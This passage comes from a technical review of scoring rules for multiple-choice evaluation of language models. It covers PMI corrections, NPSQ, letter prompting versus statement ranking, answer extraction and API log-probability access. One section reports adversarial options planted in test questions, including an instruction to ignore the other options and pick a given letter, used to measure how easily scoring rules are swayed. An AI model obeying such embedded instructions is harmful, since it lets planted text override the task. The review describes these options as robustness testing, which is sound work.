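$$\frac{P(a\mid x)}{P(a)}=\frac{P(x\mid a)}{P(x)}$$

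Because $P(x)$ is the same for every answer, ranking by the left-hand side is the same as ranking answers by how probable they make the question. Two correct answers can both make the question probable without taking probability from each other. The partial scoring of Winograd sentences makes much the same correction, since leaving out the probability of the inserted name is the same as dividing the full score by that probability.

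Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of $P(a)$ without any context varied widely, because the models had not learned to predict isolated fragments. They therefore estimated it after a short text typical of the task, usually the end of the prompt. For a question such as why the bar closed, this text is the word "because". They called the resulting score domain-conditional PMI.

They tested the rule on 16 test sets, with eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models and no worked examples in the prompt. Depending on the model, it had the best or joint best accuracy on 62.5% to 87% of the sets. For the largest GPT-3, some of the results were:

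| Test | Sum | Average per token | Domain-conditional PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

Dividing out how probable an answer is in general scores almost 25 percentage points higher than the summed log-likelihood on OpenBookQA, but about 24 points lower than the average log-likelihood on HellaSwag. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that many of HellaSwag's wrong endings, which a language model wrote, fit the topic but are strange in themselves, and the correction discards that clue. In ARC Easy, many correct answers are stock phrases, which the sum scores higher because they are common.

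They also tried to show that competition between wordings caused the gains. In COPA, a test about causes and effects, a model must choose whether "The bar closed because" should end with "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". They reversed the items, giving the model "It was crowded so" or "It was 3 AM so" and scoring the ending "the bar closed" after each. Different wordings can't compete when only one ending is scored. In the original form, changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the answer's log-likelihood from about −16 to about −20. In the reversed form, the log-likelihood of "the bar closed" stayed at about −12 after the same change.

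The accuracies support this explanation less clearly than the example does. If competition had been lowering the plain sum's accuracy, that accuracy should have risen on the reversed items. It rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the two largest. For the largest GPT-3 it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while domain-conditional PMI reached 89.2% on the original items. Holtzman and colleagues think the original wording was more natural, which could have hidden a benefit from the reversal. Domain-conditional PMI clearly helped on many tests, but there is weaker evidence that it helped by removing competition.

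### When the model can see the options

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to limit how much competition there could be. They add up the probabilities of all the listed options. Whatever is left over is the most that other wordings could have taken. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two most probable options, competition cannot have changed the model's pick when

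$$1-\sum_i P(a_i\mid x)<P(a_1\mid x)-P(a_2\mid x)$$

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The remaining 0.10 is less than the 0.20 gap between them, so "puddle" would still rank lower even if that whole 0.10 belonged to other words for a puddle.

They applied this test to six models on OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. When the models couldn't see the options, the test ruled out an effect of competition for fewer than 20% of the questions, for every model and dataset. Competition could have changed the other answers, but the test doesn't show that it did. A simple remedy is to show the model the options. When the prompt included a lettered list of options and two worked examples, competition could have affected at most about 5% of the instruction-tuned models' answers.

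For all four models, the options' share of the probability rose from under 5% when they were hidden to over 98% when they were shown as a lettered list. If competition had been the main obstacle, accuracy should have risen too. The next table gives the accuracies on MMLU with one worked example, where guessing would get 25%.

| Model | Options hidden, sum | Options hidden, PMI | Lettered list, sum | Lettered list, PMI |
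|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie (base) | 34.2% | 36.9% | 26.4% | 29.7% |
| GPT-3 davinci (base) | 38.5% | 41.8% | 41.2% | 28.8% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL (instruction-tuned) | 34.2% | 39.9% | 54.3% | 38.3% |
| text-davinci-003 (further trained) | 47.5% | 51.9% | 65.3% | 52.9% |

Showing the options greatly helped the two models with further training, but it brought the smaller base model close to guessing. That model had learned to put its probability on the letters but not which letter was right. The PMI correction helped all four models when the options were hidden, but with the lettered list it lowered the two stronger models' accuracy by 12 to 16 points. When nearly all the probability is already on the options, there is little competition left to correct, and dividing by the probability of a bare letter after "Answer:" may mostly add noise.

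Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend hiding the options from base models and correcting the score, but showing instruction-tuned models a lettered list and using the uncorrected score. Statement ranking always hides the options, so it is closer to the setting where the correction helped. But instruction-tuned models did best when shown the list, and the correction recovered only part of the difference. With the options hidden and the score corrected, text-davinci-003 reached 51.9%, 13 points below its score with the list.

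They also point out that the correction penalises an answer that fits many questions. For a question about Australia's largest city, "Sydney" might have a probability of 0.70 and "Brisbane" 0.05. If their neutral probabilities are 0.020 and 0.001, the ratios are 35 and 50, so Brisbane ranks first even though the model gave Sydney fourteen times the probability. Here, different questions compete for one answer, whereas Holtzman and colleagues describe different wordings competing to answer one question.

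### How much the options alone decide

A related problem is that a model may prefer an option before it has seen the question. Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, a paper that appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, measured how often this decides the answer. They take the two highest-scoring options, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and score them again with the question $q$ removed. With $C$ for any list of options in the prompt, and log-likelihood as the score, they split the lead of $a_1$ into two parts:

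$$\Delta_{\text{choice}}=\log\frac{P(a_1\mid C)}{P(a_2\mid C)}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{question}}=\log\frac{P(a_1\mid q,C)}{P(a_2\mid q,C)}-\Delta_{\text{choice}}$$

Choice sensitivity is the share of questions for which $\Delta_{\text{choice}}$ is larger than $\Delta_{\text{question}}$, meaning that more than half of the lead is present without the question. In the example about the capital, Sydney leads Canberra by log(0.40/0.35), or 0.13. Without the question, its lead is log(0.020/0.002), or 2.30, so the question contributed −2.17, a shift towards Canberra that was too small to eliminate Sydney's lead.

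Cho and colleagues measured choice sensitivity for models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families on HellaSwag, ARC Challenge and MMLU. Sensitivity was about 50% to 60% with the options hidden and 20% to 40% with the options shown. Larger models were generally less sensitive when the options were hidden, and instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than base models in all but one case. Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't reduce sensitivity.

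Normalising by length didn't reduce it either, and sometimes increased it. Cho and colleagues write that they divided by the number of tokens, but they ran the tests with EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness, whose standard length-normalised score divides by bytes. It is therefore unclear which rule they used.

A choice that depends mostly on the options can still be right. On MMLU with the options hidden, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was right in about 59% of cases where the question contributed more to its choice, and in about 32% of cases where the options contributed more. When it had to choose a letter from a list, the figures were about 70% and 60%. A list of options can contain real clues, as the classifier that beat chance on TruthfulQA without seeing the questions also showed. When a model uses such clues, its test score overstates how well it understood the questions.

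To remove this influence, Cho and colleagues propose the Normalized Probability Shift by the Question (NPSQ):

$$\text{NPSQ}(a)=\frac{\log P(a\mid q,C)-\log P(a\mid C)}{-\log P(a\mid C)}=1-\frac{\log P(a\mid q,C)}{\log P(a\mid C)}$$

The numerator is the increase in log-likelihood that the question produces. When the options are hidden, this is essentially the PMI score. The denominator is the largest possible increase, since no probability can exceed 1. NPSQ is therefore the share of the possible increase that the question produces, and it is zero for every option when there is no question.

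NPSQ agrees with PMI on the capital of Australia, giving Canberra 0.83 and Sydney 0.77. On the largest city, it gives Sydney 0.91 and Brisbane 0.57, avoiding PMI's mistake. NPSQ accounts for the fact that an already common answer has less room to rise. These numbers are constructed, so they don't show how often the two rules would differ in practice.

Cho and colleagues tested NPSQ on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by replacing one wrong option in each question with an absurd one that was easy to predict.

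- **"Hello, everyone." (options hidden).** On HellaSwag, the sum picked this greeting for 93.19% of the questions, and accuracy fell by 54.23 points.
- **A longer, highly predictable speech of welcome (options hidden).** On ARC Challenge, the length-normalised score picked it for 41.30% of the questions, and accuracy fell by 18.17 points. NPSQ picked the greeting or the speech for fewer than 0.17% of the questions, and its accuracy changed by less than 0.05 points.
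- **An instruction to ignore the other options and pick this letter (lettered list).** On MMLU, the sum followed it for 27.47% of the questions and NPSQ for 10.13%.
- **A claim to be the answer that best fits the question (list shown, full text scored).** On MMLU, the sum picked it for 24.69% of the questions, the length-normalised score for 38.84% and NPSQ for 5.72%.

The results for the greeting and the speech follow almost directly from the formula, because an exam question does little to make "Hello, everyone." more probable. Plain PMI should resist both for the same reason, but the comparison didn't include it, so we can't tell how much NPSQ's division helps. When the options are shown, replacing one changes the scores of all the others, and NPSQ is less stable. Mistral 7B's accuracy under NPSQ fell noticeably in both tests when the options were shown.

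On the original questions, NPSQ was more accurate than the sum and the length-normalised score when the options were hidden, and slightly less accurate when they were shown. Similarly, Wiegreffe and colleagues had found that PMI was less accurate when they put the options in its neutral context, so that only the question's contribution remained, than when they left the options out.

### Choosing a rule

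An evaluator with an answer key can try every rule and keep the best. *OLMES* chose its recommendations largely this way, after comparing four rules for 15 base models on ten tests. Dividing by the number of characters was best for all 15 models on HellaSwag, and PMI was best for all 15 on OpenBookQA. On MMLU, PMI was best for eight models and dividing by characters was best for seven, but *OLMES* recommends dividing by characters because PMI requires extra computation. On every test, the recommended rule scored within about one point of each model's best rule, averaged over the models.

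*Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) adopts these choices, dividing by characters on five tests, using PMI on three, and leaving the log-likelihood unchanged on a test of grammatical minimal pairs. Reusing them is reasonable for comparing models on well-known tests, but it gives little guidance on a new set of questions. The tests where PMI works best tend to have unusual phrases as answers, which an evaluator could look for without an answer key. However, the largest GPT-3 did best with PMI on one ARC test and with the sum on the other, even though both tests consist of school science questions.

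Qian and colleagues looked for a rule whose scores rise during training, are clearly above chance and keep the models in a stable order, rather than simply taking the rule with the highest accuracy. For models with 2 billion parameters, dividing by characters came out slightly ahead, winning 55% of its comparisons with other rules. PMI won 66% of its comparisons on how clearly scores were above chance, but only 17% with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, though there were just three of those. The choice of rule can matter a lot. Two set-ups that differed in normalisation, among other things, ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders. But this method also needs tests with known answers, because all three criteria use scores from them.

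Without an answer key, an evaluator can see that the rules disagree but not which of them is right. Anyone who chooses a rule after seeing the rankings can end up choosing the one that gives the result they prefer. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the rule in advance, as Huynh did in a study based on a board game. A model was given a hidden pair of objects and had to pick, from a short fixed list, the description that would help another player identify them. Huynh chose PMI before running any model, and also computed the total log-likelihood and the average per token. The rules agreed on the chosen option only 58.0% and 63.4% of the time.

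The neutral context needs as much care as the rest of the rule. Huynh's first version left out the list of options, which was a mistake because a model's preference among the options depends on the list and its length. The final version kept the list and removed everything about the objects. Wiegreffe and colleagues had left the options out because this gave higher accuracy, but without an answer key, accuracy can't be used to make that choice.

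Huynh reported every finding under all three rules and marked those that held under only one. The conclusion for OLMo-2-7B depended on the rule, because its hints were clearly more useful to the other player than random ones under the sum and the average, but not distinguishably more useful under PMI.

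## Statement ranking compared with prompting for a choice

An evaluator who asks the model for a letter doesn't have to choose any of these rules. The letters are equally short, and the model's input contains every option. In September 2026, Bondielli and colleagues published a large comparison of letter prompting and statement ranking on the same questions.

The 88,910 questions came from ten datasets, covering subjects from school science to health. They had 5.35 options on average, so guessing would get roughly a fifth right. The 95 models were all open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, and ranged from about 0.1 billion to 104 billion parameters. They included both the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model where both existed. Statement ranking used perplexity, and prompted choice used an instruction to reply with only the letter.

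The accuracy of statement ranking rose slowly with model size and levelled off well below the best prompted scores, following nearly the same curve for base and instruction-tuned models. Small models often scored much lower with prompting than with statement ranking. But prompted accuracy rose by about the same number of points for every tenfold increase in size, and eventually far exceeded the accuracy of statement ranking. Prompting overtook statement ranking at a considerably smaller size in instruction-tuned models than in base models.

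The pattern was broadly the same on each dataset, but the model size at which prompting overtook statement ranking varied. On SciQ, a set of science questions, statement ranking was right 65% to 85% of the time, and prompting overtook it at a larger model size than on OpenBookQA.

Some of the small models' trouble with prompts probably came from unusable replies. A reply that repeated the whole list of options counted as an error, as did one with no recognisable answer. A model that gives a usable reply half the time, and guesses among five options when it does, scores 10%, half of what it would get by guessing every time. Statement ranking always picks an option, so it can't lose points this way. The published accuracies don't separate wrong choices from unusable replies, so we can't tell how much of the early gap this explains.

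### Seeing the rival answers

Bondielli and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning mainly improves how a model turns its preferences into answers, without greatly changing the probabilities it learned from text. If so, a base model may already slightly favour the right statement, and tuning teaches it to turn that preference into a clear choice. This would explain why tuning helped the prompted scores so much more than the statement scores. But the two methods differ in more than the form of the answer, because the prompt also shows the model the rival answers.

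A control experiment on 51 models with 0.135 to 67 billion parameters put the question and all the options in the prompt, then scored each option as a continuation, which avoided the need to interpret a written reply. Accuracy rose with model size about as steeply as it did for prompted choice, and the difference between the two slopes was not statistically significant (p = 0.58).

This p-value means that if the true slopes were equal, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one 58% of the time. The data give no reason to think that the slopes differ, but they don't show that the slopes are equal, because a real difference could go undetected with 51 widely scattered models. A confidence interval would show how large the difference might be, but the paper doesn't give one. The correlation between the two scores across models was only 0.54, so they can rise at similar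 rates on average and still rank two models in opposite orders.

The control weakens the explanation that large models gained mainly by writing more usable replies. If that were so, accuracy should have risen less steeply when there were no replies to interpret. The gain seems to come from something that the control and the prompt share, and both show the model the question and all the options. Bondielli and colleagues count this as part of how preferences become answers, so the control result fits their account too. But it doesn't establish whether larger models are better at comparing options or at handling the exam format.

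*ARC 'Challenge' Is Not That Challenging* (Borchmann, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of showing the model the options. Borchmann used likelihoods in both conditions. In one, he scored each answer without showing the model the others. In the other, he showed it the full list and scored the letters. The table gives the accuracies of two Llama 3.1 models, including on SIQA, a test about social situations.

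| Test | 8B, options hidden | 70B, options hidden | 8B, options shown | 70B, options shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 55% | 64% | 82% | 93% |
| OpenBookQA | 45% | 48% | 74% | 89% |
| SIQA | 50% | 52% | 66% | 76% |

On OpenBookQA and SIQA, the larger model gained only 2 or 3 points with the options hidden, but 10 to 15 with them shown. This resembles the pattern Bondielli and colleagues found, even though the model didn't have to write anything in either condition. On ARC Challenge the two gains were similar, at 9 and 11 points, perhaps because a score of 93% leaves little room for improvement. Two models from one family can't establish a trend, but these results show that much of the gap between ranking and prompting can appear without any written replies.

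Some questions make little sense without the options. For example, one ARC question is which of several things most likely has the greatest mass, and one option is a puppy. A puppy is the right answer if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if one of them is a horse. Borchmann judged that 31% of ARC Challenge questions and 21% of ARC Easy questions are hard to answer without comparing the options. Turning such a question into a statement doesn't help, because "The thing with the greatest mass is a puppy" still leaves out the other options.

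These questions probably don't account for the whole improvement. If the 70B model had guessed on all of them with the options hidden and got every one right with the options shown, its accuracy on ARC Challenge would have risen by about 23 points (three quarters of 31), but it rose by 29. The scored text also changed from a full answer to a single letter, which removes the effects of length and wording, so Borchmann's comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of seeing the options.

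A cleaner experiment would list all the candidate statements in the input and then score each full statement, so that the scored text stays the same. Bondielli and colleagues acknowledge that such intermediate formats would be valuable, but they wanted to measure likelihood in a setting as little like an exam as possible.

### What further training changes

The strongest support for their view of tuning comes from an older study, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022). It compared GPT-3 with its further-trained version, InstructGPT, giving both models five worked examples. The columns for hidden options show the best of three scoring rules (the sum, a length correction and PMI).

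| Test | GPT-3, options hidden | InstructGPT, options hidden | GPT-3, lettered list | InstructGPT, lettered list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 57.4% | 58.4% | 41.4% | 77.4% |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 76.4% | 82.4% | 70.8% | 97.6% |
| RACE-m (reading comprehension) | 57.2% | 66.8% | 50.2% | 89.6% |

Further training on instructions raised the scores with hidden options by 1 to 10 points and the scores with the list by 27 to 39. GPT-3 did worse with the list than without it, while InstructGPT did far better with it. Training on code can have a similar effect. Robinson and colleagues describe Codex as GPT-3 with further training on computer code. With the list, it did about as well as InstructGPT on two of the tests and better on OpenBookQA. They suggest that code helps because programs constantly use short names to stand for other things.

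Further training seems to improve a model's use of a list of options far more than it improves the likelihoods of separate answers. But using a list involves comparing the options, which is a large part of answering a question like the one about mass. So the model may have learned more than a better way to express its existing preferences.

Tuning could also change the underlying probabilities a great deal in conversations with users and very little elsewhere, so it is hard to conclude from bare statements that tuning leaves them mostly unchanged. The GPT-3 results on TruthfulQA showed how much the surrounding text can matter.

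The slow rise may also partly reflect the choice of score. Bondielli and colleagues didn't correct for how common each answer is, though they suggest doing so as a possible refinement. This kind of correction helped on many of Holtzman and colleagues' tests, so a corrected ranking of statements might level off at a higher accuracy. Those tests don't show whether accuracy would also rise faster with model size.

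### Small gaps and missing models

Bondielli and colleagues describe the preference for the correct statement as diffuse. As evidence, they report that the perplexities of a model's first and second choices were mostly almost equal, with some exceptions among models of 4 to 10 billion parameters. But perplexity makes such gaps look small, because it averages over all the words the statements share. For two statements $a$ and $b$ with the same number of tokens $N$,

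$$\frac{\text{perplexity}(b)}{\text{perplexity}(a)}=\left(\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}\right)^{1/N}$$

The Canberra sentence was five times as probable as the Sydney sentence. Each sentence had 7 tokens, so the Sydney sentence's perplexity was 26% higher. If each had 30 tokens, the same fivefold preference would make its perplexity only 5.5% higher, for example 13.5 instead of 12.8. Exam questions often produce long statements, so the perplexity gap can be near zero even when the preference is strong.

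Larger models also tend to have lower perplexities, which shrinks the absolute gap further. At a perplexity of 5, a difference of 5.5% is less than 0.3. The difference in summed log-likelihood would better measure how strongly a model prefers one statement, because the statements' shared beginning cancels out. It still wouldn't measure the preference for the correct statement, since the first and second choices may both be wrong.

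The selection of models also limits the results. Bondielli and colleagues meant to exclude reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their list of 95 models still includes two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, but these are unlikely to affect the main trend. Leaving out reasoning models matters more, because the leading models of late 2026 reason before they answer.

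Letting a model reason before it answers would probably widen prompting's advantage on some subjects. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni et al., 2025) tested eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of MMLU questions. On science, technology and mathematics questions, the models averaged 47.2% when told to reason step by step and 43.6% when told to give only the answer. On humanities questions, they averaged 55.0% either way. Statement ranking has no equivalent of this reasoning, because the model only scores text that the evaluator supplies.

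### When direct probabilities did better

An earlier comparison, Hu and Levy's (2023) *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, favoured measuring probabilities directly. It tested whether a model can report its own predictions about language. For example, an evaluator can compare the probabilities the model gives to "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The evaluator can also quote that phrase in a prompt, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the answer. If the model reported its predictions perfectly, both methods would give the same probabilities.

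They tested three Flan-T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. There were four tasks.

- **Predicting the last word.** The sentences stated simple facts or came from news articles published after the models' training.
- **Choosing the more plausible word.** The 395 pairs included "The archer released the arrow" and the same sentence with "interview".
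- **Judging one sentence.** The prompts asked whether a sentence was good English, with "yes" or "no" as the answer.
- **Comparing two sentences.** The prompts showed a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence and asked which was better.

Direct probabilities did as well as or better than prompts in nearly every case. The exceptions included the two davinci models, OpenAI's strongest in the study, which did relatively well with one of the prompts when choosing between plausible and implausible words. Agreement between the methods generally weakened as the task and the prompt became less like predicting the next word.

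The yes-or-no task puts prompting at a disadvantage because the model must judge a single sentence against some standard of good English, while the direct method compares the probabilities of two sentences. When the prompts showed both sentences, accuracy rose for every model that had done better than chance. The direct method was still generally more accurate, so the missing comparison explains only part of its advantage.

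This result and the one from 2026 can both be true because they concern different questions. In Hu and Levy's minimal pairs, the difference in probability mostly reflects grammar, whereas between rival answers to a factual question it also reflects how often people state each answer. A prompt can at least specify that the answer should be true.

The tasks in the prompts also differed. Exam questions with lettered answers are a common kind of text, but people seldom ask each other which word is most likely to come next in an unfinished sentence. This may have made Hu and Levy's prompts harder than ordinary factual questions. Hu and Levy also used no worked examples, and acknowledge that examples might have improved the prompted answers.

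Model size alone can't explain why the two studies differ. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the size of one of the davinci models as 175 billion parameters in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation*. That is larger than any model in the 2026 comparison, so if size were the deciding factor, prompting should have done much better than statement ranking for that model. The task and the quality of the later training probably matter more.

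Hu and Levy relate their finding to the linguistic distinction between competence, what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. They propose that if the distinction applies to language models, a model's probabilities for strings of text would be its competence and its answers to prompts its performance. A poor answer to a prompt therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. The distinction works well for grammar but is harder to extend to facts. A model could answer a question correctly when prompted but assign a low probability to the true statement because people rarely write it, and the prompted answer would then be better evidence of what the model can get right.

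### Letters and their order

Prompted choice avoids several problems with scoring answers by their likelihood. Robinson and colleagues give the example of a question about which line comes from *Macbeth*. Shakespeare's wording is unusual today, which lowers the likelihood of the correct line but not of the letter that labels it. Prompted choice also needs less computation. With four options, reading off a letter takes one run of the model, while scoring all the answers takes four, or eight with the PMI correction.

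However, the model has to match each letter to the answer it stands for, an ability that Robinson and colleagues call multiple choice symbol binding. In one example, they listed pizza, a lollipop and French beans, in that order, and GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "A", which stood for pizza. When they put the French beans first and the pizza last, GPT-3 still gave the highest probability to "A", so it was favouring the letter regardless of which food it stood for.

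They measured this by asking the same question with the options in every possible order. With $n$ options there are $n!$ orders, which makes 24 for four options. If $k_a$ is the number of orders in which the model picks answer $a$, whatever its letter, then the proportion of plurality agreement (PPA) is

$$\text{PPA}=\frac{\max_a k_a}{n!}$$

A model that picks the same answer in 18 of 24 orders has a PPA of 0.75. A model that always replies "A" picks each answer in 6 of the 24 orders, so its PPA is 0.25. The measure requires no answer key, and a model can have a high PPA while consistently choosing wrong answers.

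On 100 OpenBookQA questions, GPT-2 and the smaller InstructGPT model had consistency scores close to 25%. The large InstructGPT model and Codex scored far higher, and the original GPT-3 scored about half as high as those two. Worked examples in the prompt made the models more consistent. These differences match the accuracies in the table above, where GPT-3 lost accuracy with the lettered list and InstructGPT gained. They also help explain why the small models in the 2026 comparison did badly when prompted, since a model that can't connect letters with answers is close to guessing even if it always replies with a single letter.

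Molfese and colleagues cite work from after 2022 which found that models still favour certain positions in the list of options, and that reordering the options can change which models rank highest. Bondielli and colleagues kept the original order of the options where a dataset had one, and otherwise shuffled them. In most of the datasets the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, so a model that favours one letter gains nothing on average. But they tested each question in only one order, so their results don't show how many of a model's answers would change with another.

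One remedy is to rotate the options so that each answer appears once under each letter, and add up its probabilities. Robinson and colleagues mention that the developers of the language model Atlas did this for MMLU. Statement ranking doesn't need these rotations, which make prompting take about as much compute as scoring each answer separately.

### The first token and the written answer

Evaluators often compare only the probabilities of the answer letters as the first token of the reply, without generating the rest. The top-scoring letter can differ from the answer in a full reply, because a chatbot may begin with "The" or "Based on". Suppose it gives "The" a probability of 0.9, "A" 0.002 and "C" 0.001. The comparison picks A, although the model was very unlikely to begin with any answer letter, and its full reply may choose C.

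To measure how often this matters, Molfese and colleagues had four people read 1,000 replies from the eight models and record the intended answer, if there was one. They then compared these answers with those from automatic methods using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The first-token method had a kappa of 0.75 with the human readers when the prompt didn't require a format, and 0.94 when it required a fixed one. If the four letters were equally common, the method and the readers would have agreed on about 81% and 96% of the replies.

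The average accuracies show little of this disagreement. For free replies on MMLU-Redux, accuracy was 58.3% with the first-token method, 57.8% with a program that searched the replies for set phrases, and 59.7% with xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers. Methods that often disagree on single questions can have similar averages because some disagreements turn a right answer into a wrong one and others do the opposite. The disagreement matters more to evaluators who need to know which questions a model got right than to those who need only the total.

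Extracting an answer from a written reply can also fail. The phrase search found no answer in 5.5% of the free replies, and in 8.2% when the models reasoned step by step. Some replies paired a letter with the text of a different option, and others contained reasoning that supported one answer but ended with another. The human readers marked both kinds as invalid. In a separate test with 1,000 replies whose reasoning contradicted the final answer, the better version of xFinder marked only 1.9% as invalid.

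xFinder also sometimes answered the question itself. When Molfese and colleagues gave it deliberately ambiguous replies that didn't settle on an option, one version assigned a letter in up to 96.9% of cases. The resulting score can then partly reflect the extractor's ability instead of the model's. None of this affects statement ranking, though statement ranking can't detect a model whose reasoning contradicts its answer either.

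### How far the method changes the result

On other tests, the total scores depend heavily on the method. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared five ways of getting an answer from four models, on questions about irony, metaphor, humour and other nonliteral language. They read the models' free replies themselves, scored each answer's text, scored labels with all the options shown, had the models rate each answer on a five-point scale, and measured the similarity between the model's internal representations of each answer and the question.

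No method was best for every model, though scoring the labels was best for three. For GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, free replies were slightly more accurate, and even scoring the separate answer texts beat scoring the labels. Showing the options therefore doesn't guarantee a higher score, even for a model trained to follow instructions. For davinci, the best method depended on the kind of language, with three methods each best for at least one kind. The choice of method seemed to matter more for the weaker models.

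The study uses a single collection with 20 to 40 questions for each kind of language, so the exact order of the methods may not hold for factual questions. The reasons for choosing a method before seeing the results also apply here, and Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest registering the analysis in advance.

A change of method can also look like progress. Borchmann tried to reproduce developers' published ARC Challenge scores both with the answer options hidden and with them shown. From the closest matches, he inferred that Meta switched to showing the options between Llama 2 and Llama 3, and that Mistral and DeepSeek made similar changes. This evidence is indirect, but the two methods give such different scores on ARC Challenge that they are fairly easy to tell apart. Llama 3.1 70B scored 20 points lower on ARC Challenge than on ARC Easy with the options hidden, but only 5 points lower with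 them shown, so most of the apparent extra difficulty of ARC Challenge came from the testing method.

The same caution applies when one table combines several methods. In Raimondi and colleagues' mathematics test, Qwen3-Coder 30B scored 89.4% using length-normalised likelihood, while GPT-5 scored 90.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.9% using prompted replies. The difference of about 1.5 points between the best open model and the best closed one could reflect the models, the methods or both.

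### Which commercial models provide the probabilities

Raimondi and colleagues had to mix the methods. A developer can limit which probabilities outsiders see, and access has become narrower for some of the most capable models. Statement ranking needs the probability of every token in a text that the evaluator supplies, while scoring letters needs only the probabilities of a few possible next tokens.

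OpenAI used to provide probabilities for supplied text. Hu and Levy report that in 2023 it stopped letting users obtain the log-probability of an arbitrary token from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. For current models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. The 3 September entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) also states that GPT-6 Astra doesn't support log-probabilities. The entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November, doesn't mention log-probabilities.

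Even for the models with the "none" setting, the option the guide describes covers only the text the model writes. An evaluator could use it to compare letters at the start of a reply, but not to compute the perplexity of a supplied statement. Turning off reasoning also means the model isn't tested in the condition where it performs best.

In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI service would return the log-probability of each chosen token and its top alternatives. J_Kvt later reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that the feature still worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the newer models. A reply said this was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. The exchange doesn't cover Gemini 4.

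The evidence about Anthropic's models is one case from outside the company, in which Raimondi and colleagues could not get token probabilities for Claude Sonnet 4.5 through the public interface they used. Researchers who want to rank statements therefore work mainly with open-weight models, where they can compute every probability themselves. On commercial models that return log-probabilities for their own output, they can still use scores that depend on a single token the model writes, such as a letter or the word "True".

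## Scoring truth more directly

The probability of the word "True" can also help when a statement is true but hardly anyone would say it, a problem that remains even when every token probability is available. For example, "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" is true but odd, while the false statement that it does not mean "nose" ends with a word that fits better. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that in Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between truth and log-probability was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated translations. Ranking these statements by likelihood would therefore mostly put false ones first.

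An evaluator can score truth more directly in two ways. One is to ask the model whether a statement is true and use the probability of "True" as the score. The other is to tell the model that a true or a false statement follows, and measure how much that changes the statement's probability.

### Asking whether an answer is true

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), introduced the standard version of P(True). The prompt gives a question, such as "Who was the first president of the United States?", and a proposed answer, such as "George Washington". It then asks whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False, and ends where the letter should come. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)" at that point.

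"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" reports that the largest models it tested chose well among lettered options, with well-calibrated probabilities. But accuracy and calibration both fell considerably when the last option was replaced with "none of the above". A model choosing from a list only has to rate the right option above the others, but to use "none of the above" properly, it has to judge whether any of them is right. A true-or-false question tests that judgment for one answer at a time.

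Kadavath and colleagues used base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. For the true-or-false test, they took the correct answer and one random incorrect answer to each question in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. The largest model's P(True) was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. The model's own answers were harder to judge than answers written by people. P(True) still tended to be higher for its correct answers, but it was poorly calibrated unless the prompt contained many worked examples from the same test.

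Showing the model several of its own answers also helped. Kadavath and colleagues sampled five answers to each question, listed them all in the prompt and asked whether one was correct. In their example, the question is who was the third US president, and the model has to judge the answer James Monroe. The list has Thomas Jefferson twice and Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. This improved the judgments on every short-answer task, but helped less when the answers were computer programs or worked solutions to maths problems. The list gives the model alternatives to compare, as a multiple-choice prompt does, and the repetition of Jefferson is also a clue.

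Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't distinguish the truth from what people say. The prompt is about whether a statement is true, but a writer who believes a myth would mark it as true, so a base model may still give the popular answer.

### Reading the token

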